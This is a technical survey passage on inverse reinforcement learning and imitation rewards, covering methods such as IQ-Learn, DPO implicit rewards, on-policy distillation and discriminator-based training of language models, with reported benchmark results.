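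The proof fails at the second step if the expert is stochastic. In the courier example, all three routes appear in the recordings, so every move earns 1. The river path has two stages and returns 1.9, while the bridge and the hill return 1 each. The learner would take the river path every time, although the expert takes it on only 61% of trips. No other fixed reward would solve this without an entropy bonus, because some deterministic policy is always optimal.

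For robots, Ciosek used a reward of 1 minus the squared distance to the nearest expert pair, which the theorem does not cover. This method was competitive with GAIL and SQIL on four simulated robots, and all the methods except cloning did well with 16 demonstration episodes. Training it on Hopper took 99 minutes, compared with 214 minutes for GAIL and 17 seconds for cloning. In Arulkumaran and Lillrank's tests, random expert distillation scored well below the recorded episodes, with 641 against an average of 1,078 on Hopper and −1,374 against 787 on the two-legged HalfCheetah.

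### Reading a reward off a policy

A soft-optimal policy already implies a reward, so another approach is to learn the policy or its action values and calculate the reward from them. *IQ-Learn* (2021) does this with action values. Any function Q determines a soft-optimal policy, exp(Q − V) when λ = 1, and exactly one reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)].

The algorithm can therefore search over Q alone, without alternating between a policy and a discriminator. It raises the implied reward on the expert's steps, lowers the value of the starting state, and penalises large rewards. (With continuous actions, it also needs a second network to approximate the policy.) The results from a single demonstration were much better than GAIL's:

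| Robot | GAIL | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

*IQ-Learn* also reports a correlation of 0.99 on Hopper between its inferred rewards and the true ones, both summed over whole episodes. Potential shaping largely cancels in these sums, so the inferred rewards could match the true totals closely and still be wrong about individual steps.

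*Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning* (2024) later decoded the rewards for individual steps in a different set of simulated tasks. IQ-Learn's correlation with the true reward was 0.49 for a hopping robot, 0.65 for Walker, 0.79 for Cheetah and 0.88 for a four-legged robot. The paper's own method, which adds a learned model of the environment to the same objective, reached between 0.87 and 0.93. Even these correlations are weak evidence of how accurate the rewards are in situations that a trained robot seldom meets, which is where a new learner starts. *IQ-Learn* warns that its rewards depend on the environment's dynamics and can't simply be moved to a new setting.

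Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, start with behavioural cloning and turn the cloned policy into a reward:

r(s,a) = α [ log π_clone(a|s) − log p(a|s) ],

where α is an entropy weight and p is a prior policy, which chooses all actions with equal probability. For a finite set of actions and α = 1, this is the log-probability reward plus a constant. With three routes the constant is log 3, so the courier's rewards for the river path, the bridge and the hill become 0.61, 0.11 and −2.89.

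The constant is useful in states the demonstrations don't cover. A well-designed clone falls back on the prior there, and the reward is zero. In familiar states the clone's typical actions earn more than zero, so reinforcement learning steers the learner back towards those states. Ordinary neural networks do not fall back on the prior by themselves and often become confident about extreme actions, so Watson and colleagues designed networks that return to the prior in unfamiliar states.

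The last stage of training uses an entropy weight smaller than α, because with a weight equal to α the clone would already be optimal. This is the same sharpening that made the learner in the earlier example seek out predictable states, but here it helps by correcting a clone that drifts away from the demonstrations.

Watson and colleagues tested policies in a small grid with a forbidden state, then added wind that none of the learners had trained with. Without wind, cloning and the new method matched the expert's return of 1.237. With wind, the expert's policy for the windy grid scored 0.052, the new method 0.044, GAIL 0.043, and cloning and IQ-Learn 0.002 each. The new method also did well on a simulated hand whose actions have many dimensions, where discriminator-based methods did poorly.

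Survival bias appeared here too. On tasks such as picking up an object, the log-ratio to the prior was usually positive, so the learner could collect more reward by not finishing. Watson and colleagues made every reward negative by subtracting the largest value the ratio could take, and the method then learned these tasks from up to 200 human demonstrations. They designed the reward to bring the learner back to the demonstrated behaviour, and do not present it as the expert's true reward.

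### Training a new learner on the recovered reward

If an inferred reward captures the task, a new learner should be able to learn the task from scratch using only that reward. When Fu and colleagues introduced AIRL in 2017, they set a harder test by changing the environment before training the new learner. They moved the opening in a maze wall in one experiment and disabled two of Ant's legs in another, so that it had to walk differently. A reward that depended only on the state trained a new learner almost as well as the true reward did in the changed maze, but much worse than the true reward did on Ant. Rewards that could also depend on the action transferred badly in both.

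*f-IRL* (2020) reports that AIRL did poorly on standard robots "even after tremendous tuning", and that other groups had found the same. The paper also retrained learners from scratch in the original environment, using rewards inferred from as little as one demonstration. Rewards from its own method and from a version of maximum entropy IRL both trained near-expert policies. Both methods learn a reward that is meant to stay fixed after training, unlike GAIL's.

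*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) ran the retraining test on GAIL-style rewards and found that the rewards failed even in the environment where the demonstrations came from. With 100 expert episodes for each robot, new learners on Ant ended with a negative return, and those on the other robots stopped improving well below the expert's level. GAIL's reward has to be right only near the current policy, whereas older IRL methods trained the policy fully after every change to the reward, so each reward had to work for a learner starting from scratch.

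Their remedy is to train the discriminator on the behavior of unskilled policies as well. It uses episodes from all past policies instead of just the latest one, averages five discriminators that each learned from a different policy, and occasionally resets a policy to random weights. New learners then came much closer to the expert, though sometimes slowly.

To speed up retraining, Sapora and colleagues added potential shaping, which can make the best policy easier to find. They evolved the shaping term over 300 generations. In each generation, they trained a new learner with each of 64 variations, then moved the term towards the variations whose learners improved fastest. This search uses far more simulated experience than it saves in a single retraining run, so it makes sense only where simulated experience is easy to get and experience in the target environment is hard to get.

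Two more tests changed the environment. In one, a random action replaced the learner's choice 5% of the time. In the other, the robots had different limb lengths and joint ranges. Learners retrained on the inferred rewards beat behavioural cloning in both tests, and the shaping term helped further. Cloning's performance fell most when the robot's body changed.

Rewards learned from people's preferences can fail in the same way. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that some of these rewards could not train a new policy from scratch, even though the policy trained alongside the reward had seemed to perform well. How badly they failed depended on the reward model's design and the behaviour in its training data. McKinney and colleagues called for more evaluations based on retraining.

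*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) tested transfer more recently, on a simulated moon lander. The algorithm inferred a reward without wind, and a policy trained on that reward also landed well after the simulator added random wind. This is a fairly small change, since the landing pad doesn't move and the engines work as before.

Villin and colleagues found that rewards inferred from one environment transferred worse than a cloned policy, the opposite of what Sapora and colleagues had found. Differences in design may explain the disagreement. Sapora and colleagues' discriminators took only states as input, which rules out many of the compatible rewards, and moving forward remained the goal whatever the length of the robot's legs. Villin and colleagues allowed the reward to depend on the action, changed the transitions themselves, and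 reported the worst result among 1,000 new environments.

The experiments also help separate the benefit of inferring a reward from the benefit of seeing the expert in more environments. They include RIME, which imitates experts in several environments but learns a single policy and no transferable reward. On the set of environments that differed by similar amounts, RIME's worst-case loss was 4.91. This was about a third of the loss from cloning in one environment, and much closer to the loss from IRL that cycled through all ten. Most of the improvement over cloning therefore didn't require transferring a reward.

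Inferring a reward had a clearer advantage on the set whose environments differed in more varied ways, where no single policy could suit them all. RIME's loss there was 24.47, worse than cloning's and about twice that of IRL that chose the most informative environments. When the training environments all revealed the same information about the reward, the methods performed about equally well on them, and inferring a reward brought no benefit.

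## Language-model experiments with log-probability rewards

Researchers have used the log-probability reward to train language models in two main ways. Some take a model fine-tuned on demonstrations and use its own log-probabilities to train it further. Others score a student model's text with the log-probabilities of a separate teacher model.

### Fine-tuning as inverse Q-learning

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li and colleagues prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse soft Q-learning, the method that *IQ-Learn* applied to simulated robots. Each function Q that the method considers implies a policy, π = exp(Q − V), and a reward. For a language model, the reward for adding token a to the text s is Q(s,a) − V(s′), where s′ is the longer text and there is no discounting. Without the usual penalty on large rewards, the objective to maximise is

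E_E Σ [ Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁) ] − E[V(s₀)],

which is the expert's total reward minus the value of the prompt s₀.

Since Q(sₜ,aₜ) equals log π(aₜ|sₜ) + V(sₜ), each term in the sum is log π(aₜ|sₜ) + V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁). Adding up the terms cancels every intermediate V and leaves only V(s₀), because the value at the end of the text is zero. The last part of the objective then removes V(s₀) as well. The result is

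E_E Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ),

the log-likelihood that supervised fine-tuning maximises.

When transitions are random, the values still cancel on average over the expert's behaviour, so *IQ-Learn* without its penalty reduces to behavioural cloning in any environment, not just in text generation.

The cancellation also means that fine-tuning does not determine V, whose values are the ones that can be chosen freely in Cao and colleagues' theorem. For example, adding 5 to Q for every token that could follow a certain text changes the implied token rewards but not the likelihood.

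Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. The proof assumes a strongly convex penalty on rewards, whereas the equivalence with fine-tuning assumes no penalty, so the two results apply to different training objectives.

### Why the raw reward favours short answers

A fine-tuned model is already optimal for its own log-probability when the entropy weight is 1, so reinforcement learning with that reward can change the model only if the weight is below 1. The model then shifts towards its most probable answers, which tend to be short because extra tokens can't raise the total log-probability. The learner in the earlier example stopped too soon for the same reason.

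To correct for length, Li and colleagues save a copy of the model halfway through fine-tuning and subtract its log-probability:

r(s,a) = log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s),

where π_SFT is the fully fine-tuned model. This reward is positive for tokens that became more probable in the second half of training and negative for those that became less probable.

They tested it on four pre-trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on 100,000 examples from Open-Orca, a public dataset that includes many answers written by language models. They then applied reinforcement learning on the same prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the resulting answers with those of the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning. The table shows how often it chose the new answer on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, with ties counting as half.

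| Model | Log-probability alone | Log-probability plus value terms | Half-trained copy subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 59.3% | 62.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44.9% | 52.9% | 55.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 51.8% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 48.1% | 56.0% | 58.9% |

Training on the raw log-probability made all four models worse than fine-tuning alone, but subtracting the half-trained copy's log-probability made all four better than fine-tuning alone. If GPT-4o tends to favour longer answers, some of this difference may be due to length rather than quality.

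The middle column adds V(s) − V(s′) to the log-probability, with V computed from the model's own scores. Over a whole answer, these terms add up to the value of the prompt, which is the same for every answer. So in theory the first two rewards have the same best policy, yet their results differ by 8 to 13 points. Including V changes how noisy the updates are but not their average, which may partly explain the difference.

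Subtracting the half-trained copy changes the best policy itself. Suppose a KL penalty of weight β keeps the learner close to π_SFT. The best policy is then proportional to

π_SFT × (π_SFT/π_half)^(1/β).

If the second half of fine-tuning doubled an answer's probability, this policy doubles it again at β = 1, before rescaling. The improvement suggests that pushing the model further in the direction of fine-tuning helps. It is weaker evidence that the log-probabilities contain the reward that guided the demonstrators. A copy of the model from about halfway through fine-tuning worked best, while an earlier one made the rewards noisier and a later one was too similar to the final model.

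Scoring each token also helped. When Li and colleagues gave the same total reward all at once at the end of the answer, Arena-Hard results were 0.6 to 10.9 points lower. To illustrate the token rewards, they took a correct answer to a question about overtime pay at 1.2 times the normal rate and changed 1.2 to 2.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while most other tokens scored about the same as before.

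### Does every language model contain a reward model?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, make a broader claim, that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general reward model. They treat the model's logits, the raw scores that softmax converts into probabilities, as the Q-function. The reward they derive, which they call endogenous, is

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′).

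For a complete answer, the values cancel as before, leaving λ log π(answer|prompt) + V(prompt). The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so the endogenous reward ranks answers by their probability.

Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy would not reveal the true reward. Their main theorem, which assumes that the expert is soft-optimal for the true reward, therefore concerns comparisons between answers. Under the standard model of preferences, the probability that someone prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between the answers' rewards. The theorem bounds the error in this probability by λHε/2, where H is the length of the answers in tokens and ε is the largest error in any of the model's log-probabilities. With λ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is uninformative for answers longer than 200 tokens, because it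 exceeds 1, the largest possible error in a probability.

The free values don't affect comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, because they cancel. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, points out that the result assumes the training data are near-optimal expert demonstrations. This assumption is the weak point, because text from the web does not satisfy it, although carefully chosen fine-tuning examples may come close. If a misconception is more common in that text than the correct answer, a model that predicts the text well will give the misconception the higher reward.

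Li, Xu and colleagues found that the endogenous reward outperformed prompting a language model to act as a judge, and that it could also outperform reward models trained on human preferences. Their formula also covers scoring an answer by asking the model "Is the answer correct?" and using the log-probability of "Yes". This score measures the probability of a verdict, which can be low even when the answer is common.

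They also prove that reinforcement learning with the endogenous reward improves the worst-case error, making it grow linearly with the length of the text instead of quadratically. But as with the raw log-probability, further training can change the model only if entropy is given less weight, and it then makes probable answers more probable.

### The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation

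Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, one that people chose and one that they rejected. It starts from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with a reference model π_ref as the original model. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and Z(x) is the rescaling constant. Z(x) cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt, so DPO can train the policy directly, without a separate reward model. For example, if training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 1 the implied chance of preferring the chosen answer is 80%.

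This kind of reward measures how much a model's probabilities have changed from the reference model's. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared this implicit reward with an explicit reward model, which adds a layer that converts the network's internal representation of an answer into a score. They trained both types on the same preference data, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The implicit rewards were less reliable when the test answers were paraphrases or translations, but did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code.

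Their explanation is that an implicit reward depends heavily on the exact tokens. Raising the probability of one answer may leave the probability of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. An explicit reward model can more easily give both answers similar scores if the network represents them similarly.

### Rewarding a student beyond its teacher

On-policy distillation minimises the reverse KL divergence between a student and a teacher on text that the student writes. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, rewrite this objective by adding and subtracting the log-probability of a reference model:

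E_π[log π_T − log π] = E_π[log π_T − log π_ref] − KL(π‖π_ref),

where π_T is the teacher. The reward is now log π_T − log π_ref, which has the same form as DPO's implicit reward, and the KL penalty has equal weight. The reference can be any model that gives some probability to everything the student writes, because it cancels out.

It stops cancelling when the reward has a different weight, w. The best policy is then proportional to

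π_T^w × π_ref^(1−w).

At w = 1 the exponent on the reference is zero. A weight between 0 and 1 gives a compromise between the two models, and a weight above 1 moves the student past the teacher, away from the reference.

Yang and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning on mathematics and another on programming, then distilled each of these teachers into the original model. The scores are averages over four mathematics and three programming benchmarks.

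| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student, w = 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Student, w = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |

The student with w = 1.25 outperformed both teachers. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher's score only to 46.9, so stopping the teacher's training too early does not fully explain the student's advantage. A single student trained on both teachers also outperformed them, scoring 47.7 in mathematics and 62.0 in programming.

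Here the log-ratio may reflect a real reward, because the teacher was trained on one. If the teacher were exactly optimal for a reward with a KL penalty, w = 1.25 would give the optimal policy for the same reward with a penalty one-fifth smaller. The log-ratio can't be interpreted this way when the teacher and reference are unrelated models. In another experiment, with a smaller student, Yang and colleagues got better results using the teacher's earlier version as the reference than using the untrained student.

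At w = 1.5, training could become unstable and performance could fall, which Yang and colleagues attribute to tokens with extreme log-ratios. For example, suppose an answer has a probability of 0.1% under the teacher and one in a hundred million under the reference. Two other answers have probabilities of 90% and 9.9% under the teacher and about 50% each under the reference. The best student gives the rare answer a probability of 0.1% at w = 1, 1.6% at w = 1.25 and 20% at w = 1.5, even though that answer is very unlikely under both models.

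### When the teacher scores text it would not write

Training can also go wrong at equal weight. Cui and colleagues compared two pairs of models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. In the first pair, the teacher (JustRL-1.5B) had been trained with reinforcement learning from the same model used as the student. In the second, the teacher was Qwen3-4B and the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had only been pre-trained.

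| Model | Accuracy | Answers that hit the length limit | Severely repetitive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First teacher | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| First student, before | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| First student, after | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Second teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Second student, before | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Second student, after | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The first student gained 16.2 points. The second gained 5.2, but nearly all its answers ran to the 8,192-token limit. Its training loss levelled off as smoothly as the first student's, so the problem was not visible in the loss.

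To find the cause, Cui and colleagues took answers the students had written before distillation and ranked them by the average difference between the teacher's log-probability and the student's, which weights the updates. They then divided the answers into ten groups by rank. For the first pair, the higher-ranked groups contained more correct answers, and the answers were closer in length to the teacher's. For the second pair, accuracy was close to zero in every group, while length and repetition increased with rank. One answer in the top group consisted almost entirely of "T 10", repeated 2,043 times.

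The definition of the score suggests why such text ranks highly. The average difference in log-probability over the student's possible next tokens is minus the reverse KL, so this average is never positive. It is negative where the two models disagree about ordinary text. In a long repetitive passage, both models can predict the next token almost perfectly, so the difference is close to zero, which is a relatively high score.

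A teacher can give repetition a high score and still almost never produce it. Suppose the teacher has a one-in-a-billion chance of starting a certain loop, but then continues it with probability 0.9999 at each token. Over 8,000 tokens, the average log-probability is about −0.003 per token, close to the maximum of zero. The training program also averaged the loss over the tokens in each answer, so a bad first step counted only an eighth as much in an answer of 8,192 tokens as in one of 1,024.

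A good demonstrator can thus be unreliable at scoring behaviour it would not produce. The teacher's log-probabilities measure how well each token follows from the text so far, even when that text is already nonsense. The racing car that leaves the track and then drives correctly on the grass is a similar case. The collapse into repetition comes from using the teacher's token scores in approximate training on text unlike the teacher's own. The exact objective would not favour it, because the only policy that minimises reverse KL over whole answers is the teacher's, which almost never repeats itself.

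Razin and colleagues give an example of the reverse, a model that can recognise correct answers but not generate them. They trained a model's implicit reward to identify Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. On new networks, it distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, but the model generated no correct routes. This can happen because training an implicit reward only has to raise the probability of correct answers relative to the reference model, and that probability can remain tiny.

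### Repairing the collapse, and what students gain

Cui and colleagues found two remedies that left the teacher unchanged. The first was to ignore answers that reached the length limit. Average accuracy on four sets of competition problems rose from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about a tenth of the answers still contributed to training. With two larger teachers, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 10.9% and from 10.5% to 13.1%. The second remedy was to start from a student that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. This student rarely wrote repetitive text, so the teacher's scores had little repetition to amplify, and average accuracy reached 16.4%.

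The earlier finding that successful students solved no new problems comes from a test on 90 AIME problems, with 256 answers sampled for each. Cui and colleagues compared the first pair's original student with two versions of it trained by different teachers. When only a trained version had solved a problem, they sampled 768 more answers from the original student and checked the solutions by hand. The original student solved 73 problems, and the trained versions solved 65 and 63.

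The gap in these totals overstates the loss, because only the original student received the extra attempts. Training helped by making the student more reliable. With the first teacher, the success rate rose on 90.6% of the problems the original student could already solve, and the average increase on those problems was 22.6 points. The experiments used small models and covered only mathematics.

Distillation can also make a student less varied than its teacher. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, found that next-token entropy was at least 1 for 18.5% of the teacher's tokens but only 6.8% of the student's. The exact optimum would preserve this variety, so the reduction must come from limits on the student or on its training.

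In a simplified test, Jin and colleagues trained a student to choose among 80 options, sampling only from its current top ten. The student's top-ranked option changed about 7 times during training when the teacher's distribution was concentrated, and 84 times when it was spread out. They then trained language models, adding a forward KL term wherever the teacher was uncertain. The share of mathematics problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points, depending on the student's size.

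### How much of the teacher's signal is necessary

The exact size of the log-probability reward may not matter much. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (Lin, Long and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a reward of +1 if the teacher gave the student's token a higher probability than the student did, and −1 if it gave a lower one. Across seven pairs of models, the results were close to those of ordinary distillation. On one mathematics pair, the average score was 65.1 with the simplified reward and 64.1 with the full one.

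Most tokens did not need a reward either. In the same pair, the student scored 64.5 when the reward was +1 for tokens to which the teacher gave a much higher probability than the student did, and 0 for all others. The rewarded tokens made up less than 1.5% of the text. Lin, Long and colleagues explain that the student returns to similar situations many times. If its probability for a token rises above the teacher's, the sign of the reward reverses, so repeated small corrections can replace information about the reward's size.

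The simplified reward still corresponds to a divergence between the student and the teacher. In a single state, its average update is Σ sign(π_T(a) − π(a)) ∇π(a), which is the direction that reduces Σ |π_T(a) − π(a)|, the total absolute difference between the two policies. Distillation can therefore move the student towards the teacher without using KL divergence. Since two quite different rewards lead to nearly the same student, the student's success does not show that either reward is its goal.

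### Checking the teacher against the answer

A teacher's scores may be wrong about a student's text, so an independent check can help decide when to use them. In *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026) keep a correct answer only if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and an incorrect answer only if the teacher gives it a lower one. This avoids reinforcing plausible mistakes or discouraging correct solutions that the teacher would not have written.

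A 14-billion-parameter teacher was distilled into a 1.5-billion-parameter student. The student's average score on six benchmarks rose from 42.7 to 44.0 with ordinary distillation and to 46.9 with the filter. However, its score for following instructions fell from 52.1 to 46.3 with ordinary distillation and to 48.6 with the filter.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward*, apply a similar rule to individual tokens. They remove negative rewards from tokens in correct answers and positive rewards from tokens in incorrect ones, and report better results than ordinary distillation on six reasoning benchmarks. However, a wrong answer can contain many good steps, and this rule stops the teacher from rewarding them.

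A teacher that is right about the answer may still recommend a method the student can't reliably carry out. Suppose a teacher succeeds 90% of the time with algebra and 70% with geometry, while the student succeeds 10% of the time with algebra and 60% with geometry. Copying the teacher's choice of algebra would make the student worse. In *When to Follow the Teacher*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) prove that distillation with forward KL can lower a student's success rate in this way even when the teacher is stronger.

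Their method gives more weight to a teacher's choice if making it raises the student's chance of success, and discourages the choice if it lowers that chance. They estimate the change in the chance of success from the student's ordinary answers and final results, without generating extra continuations. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the method beat the alternatives by 2.4 points on AIME 2024 and 3.3 points on another set of competition problems. On a programming benchmark covering several languages, ordinary distillation did better.

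All three methods need a way to check answers, which exists for mathematics and programming problems but rarely for essays or advice.

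## Language-model experiments with discriminator rewards

The log-probability reward is unavailable when the expert is a human writer or a closed model such as GPT-5, which commonly returns only text. An open model may split text into different tokens from the learner's, so the two models' probabilities don't correspond token by token. In these cases, a discriminator can still compare the expert's texts with the learner's and turn the comparison into a reward.

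### Fine-tuning compared with a discriminator

*Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) compares the two directions of KL divergence between distributions over whole answers. Minimizing forward KL gives supervised fine-tuning, as before, and minimizing reverse KL requires a discriminator. The reward log D − log(1−D) is the discriminator's raw output, before conversion to a probability.

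They considered training against a changing discriminator too unstable and compute-intensive, so they never tested the reverse KL objective itself. They trained a discriminator once and used it to pick the best of several answers from a fine-tuned model. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations. A discriminator that compares GPT-4's answers with the model's may learn to recognise GPT-4's wording, which is little help in choosing among the model's own answers. They therefore took the positive examples from the fine-tuned model and the negative ones from the same model before fine-tuning. Publicly available reward models scored the answers this discriminator picked higher than those picked by two others trained on GPT-4's text.

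With GPT-4 as judge, the selected answers beat the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers in 68% of comparisons on a harmlessness task and lost in 18%. On a helpfulness task, they won 93% and lost 3%. Compared with answers selected by a reward model trained on preferences, they did better on harmlessness (42% wins, 23% losses) and slightly worse on helpfulness (32% wins, 38% losses).

The best possible discriminator of this kind computes the log-ratio of the fine-tuned model's probability to the original model's. Anyone with both models can calculate this ratio directly. It resembles the reward that Li and colleagues obtained by subtracting a half-trained copy. The ratio contains no information about the expert beyond what the model learned in fine-tuning, so any advantage of training a discriminator must come from how it generalises.

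### Self-play fine-tuning

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced SPIN, which needs no separate discriminator. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper about a training toolkit, explains that each round starts with the previous round's model answering every prompt in the demonstration data. Training then uses DPO's loss, with the demonstration as the chosen answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. The new model becomes the reference for the next round.

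The score that separates the two kinds of answer is β log(π/π_old), so the learner doubles as the discriminator. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove what the best score is for any loss of this pairwise form:

r(x,y) = log(π_E(y|x)/π_old(y|x)) + c(x),

where c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. Setting the two scores equal gives a new policy proportional to

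π_old × (π_E/π_old)^(1/β).

Suppose the expert gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B otherwise, while the old model gives A 20% of the time. After one perfectly trained round, the new model gives A 80% of the time at β = 1, 50% at β = 2 and 98% at β = 0.5. A model that already matches the expert does not change at any β. SPIN therefore assumes that the demonstrations are better than anything the model writes, and would pull a model that writes better than the expert back towards the expert.

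The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. One round of SPIN did about as well as DPO trained on 62,000 new examples, and a second round beat DPO on most of the test sets.

### Preference learning as imitation

SPIN treats demonstrations as preferences. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, argue in the other direction, that learning from preferences is a way of imitating the preferred answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward to people's choices between answers and then trains a model on that reward with a KL penalty. Their derivation has three steps:

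1. Define a policy proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)), where π₀ is the original model, and choose r so that this policy imitates the chosen answers under forward KL. The loss is the average of −r(chosen) + log Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)), summed over all possible answers y.
2. Replace π₀ in that sum with a distribution that puts half its probability on the chosen answer and half on the rejected one. Up to a constant, the loss becomes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is the standard loss for training a reward model.
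3. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength 1 then minimises the reverse KL divergence from the learner to the policy in step 1.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that RLHF converges to the distribution of chosen answers. The second step of their argument is weak, because the original model could have given many other answers. Suppose it gives A, B and C equally often, and people prefer A to B or C 90% of the time and are indifferent between B and C. If every comparison involves two different answers, A makes up 60% of the chosen answers. But the fitted reward is log 9 higher for A than for B or C, so the best policy under RLHF gives A 82% of the time. Their conclusion would hold exactly if each prompt had only two answers, both equally likely, and people always compared them.

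Xiao and colleagues' own method, DIL, minimises reverse KL to the distribution of chosen answers, which is equivalent to maximising the reward log(π_chosen/π₀) with a KL penalty of strength 1. A discriminator could estimate this density ratio, but DIL avoids adversarial training by fitting the ratio of the trained model to the original model on the chosen and rejected answers. Xiao and colleagues report that DIL outperforms existing methods on benchmarks. In the example, a model that reached DIL's stated target would give A only 60% of the time, so the two objectives are not interchangeable.

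### Imitating a closed model

According to *SODA* (2026), the usual way to copy a closed model is to fine-tune a student on text the model generates. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which adds a discriminator that changes along with the student. The discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra output layer. It reads a prompt and a complete answer and gives the answer one score. The discriminator is trained to score the expert's answer above the student's, and the student's reward is the score its answer receives. By Ma and colleagues' result, an optimal discriminator's score is the log-ratio reward, and training the student on that reward reduces reverse KL.

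The expert was GPT-5-Chat, which answered about 200,000 prompts. Both networks trained on these answers for one epoch before two epochs of adversarial training. GPT-4o then scored each student's answers against answers that it had written itself, with 50 meaning equal quality. These are the results for the largest student, Qwen2.5-14B, on held-out prompts:

| Model | Score | Average length in tokens |
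|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 51.7 | 329 |
| Student before training | 50.0 | 322 |
| Student after fine-tuning | 50.6 | 319 |
| Student after GAD | 52.1 | 439 |

GAD also beat fine-tuning for four smaller students. But the larger student's answers were a third longer than the expert's, while a perfect imitator would match the expert's length. GPT-4o's instructions listed level of detail as a criterion, so length may explain part of the gain. In almost all comparisons, human annotators also preferred GAD's answers more than half the time.

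Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-7B with three different judges. Averaged over four test sets, GAD beat fine-tuning by 0.5, 0.1 and 1.9 points. They then tried to steady the reward by filling half of each discriminator batch with answers from recent versions of the student. In the earlier example, a student that currently gives A 20% of the time faces a reward gap of 2.77 between A and B. If recent versions gave A half the time, the mixture would reduce the gap to 2.01. Adding these earlier answers improved on GAD by 1.0 to 2.0 points for two students under all three judges.

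In one GAD run, the discriminator identified the answer from the expert, GPT-5-Chat, 89% of the time on average. In theory the reward becomes constant once imitation succeeds, but this student's answers were still easy to distinguish from the expert's.

### Correctness and style

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) used a discriminator to teach reasoning without a program that checks answers. The method, RARO, uses one language model as both learner and critic. The critic sees a question with an expert's answer and a learner's answer, reasons in writing, and then picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The learner gets a reward of 1 if the critic picks its answer and less for a tie. Half the critic's examples come from earlier in training, because without them the learner cycled through a fixed set of tricks.

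| Task and model size | Fine-tuning | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | none available |

In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a set of general mathematics problems. The poetry figures measure how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

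In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) found that a discriminator reward alone improved a model's style but not its correctness. Their demonstrations included human repairs to faulty programs. A model trained only to fool the discriminator learned to make small edits, as people do, but its repairs were no more likely to work. A model trained only on test results became more accurate but rewrote whole programs. Their method, VARL, gives a reward equal to the discriminator's score, D, if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. With VARL, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed close to human size.

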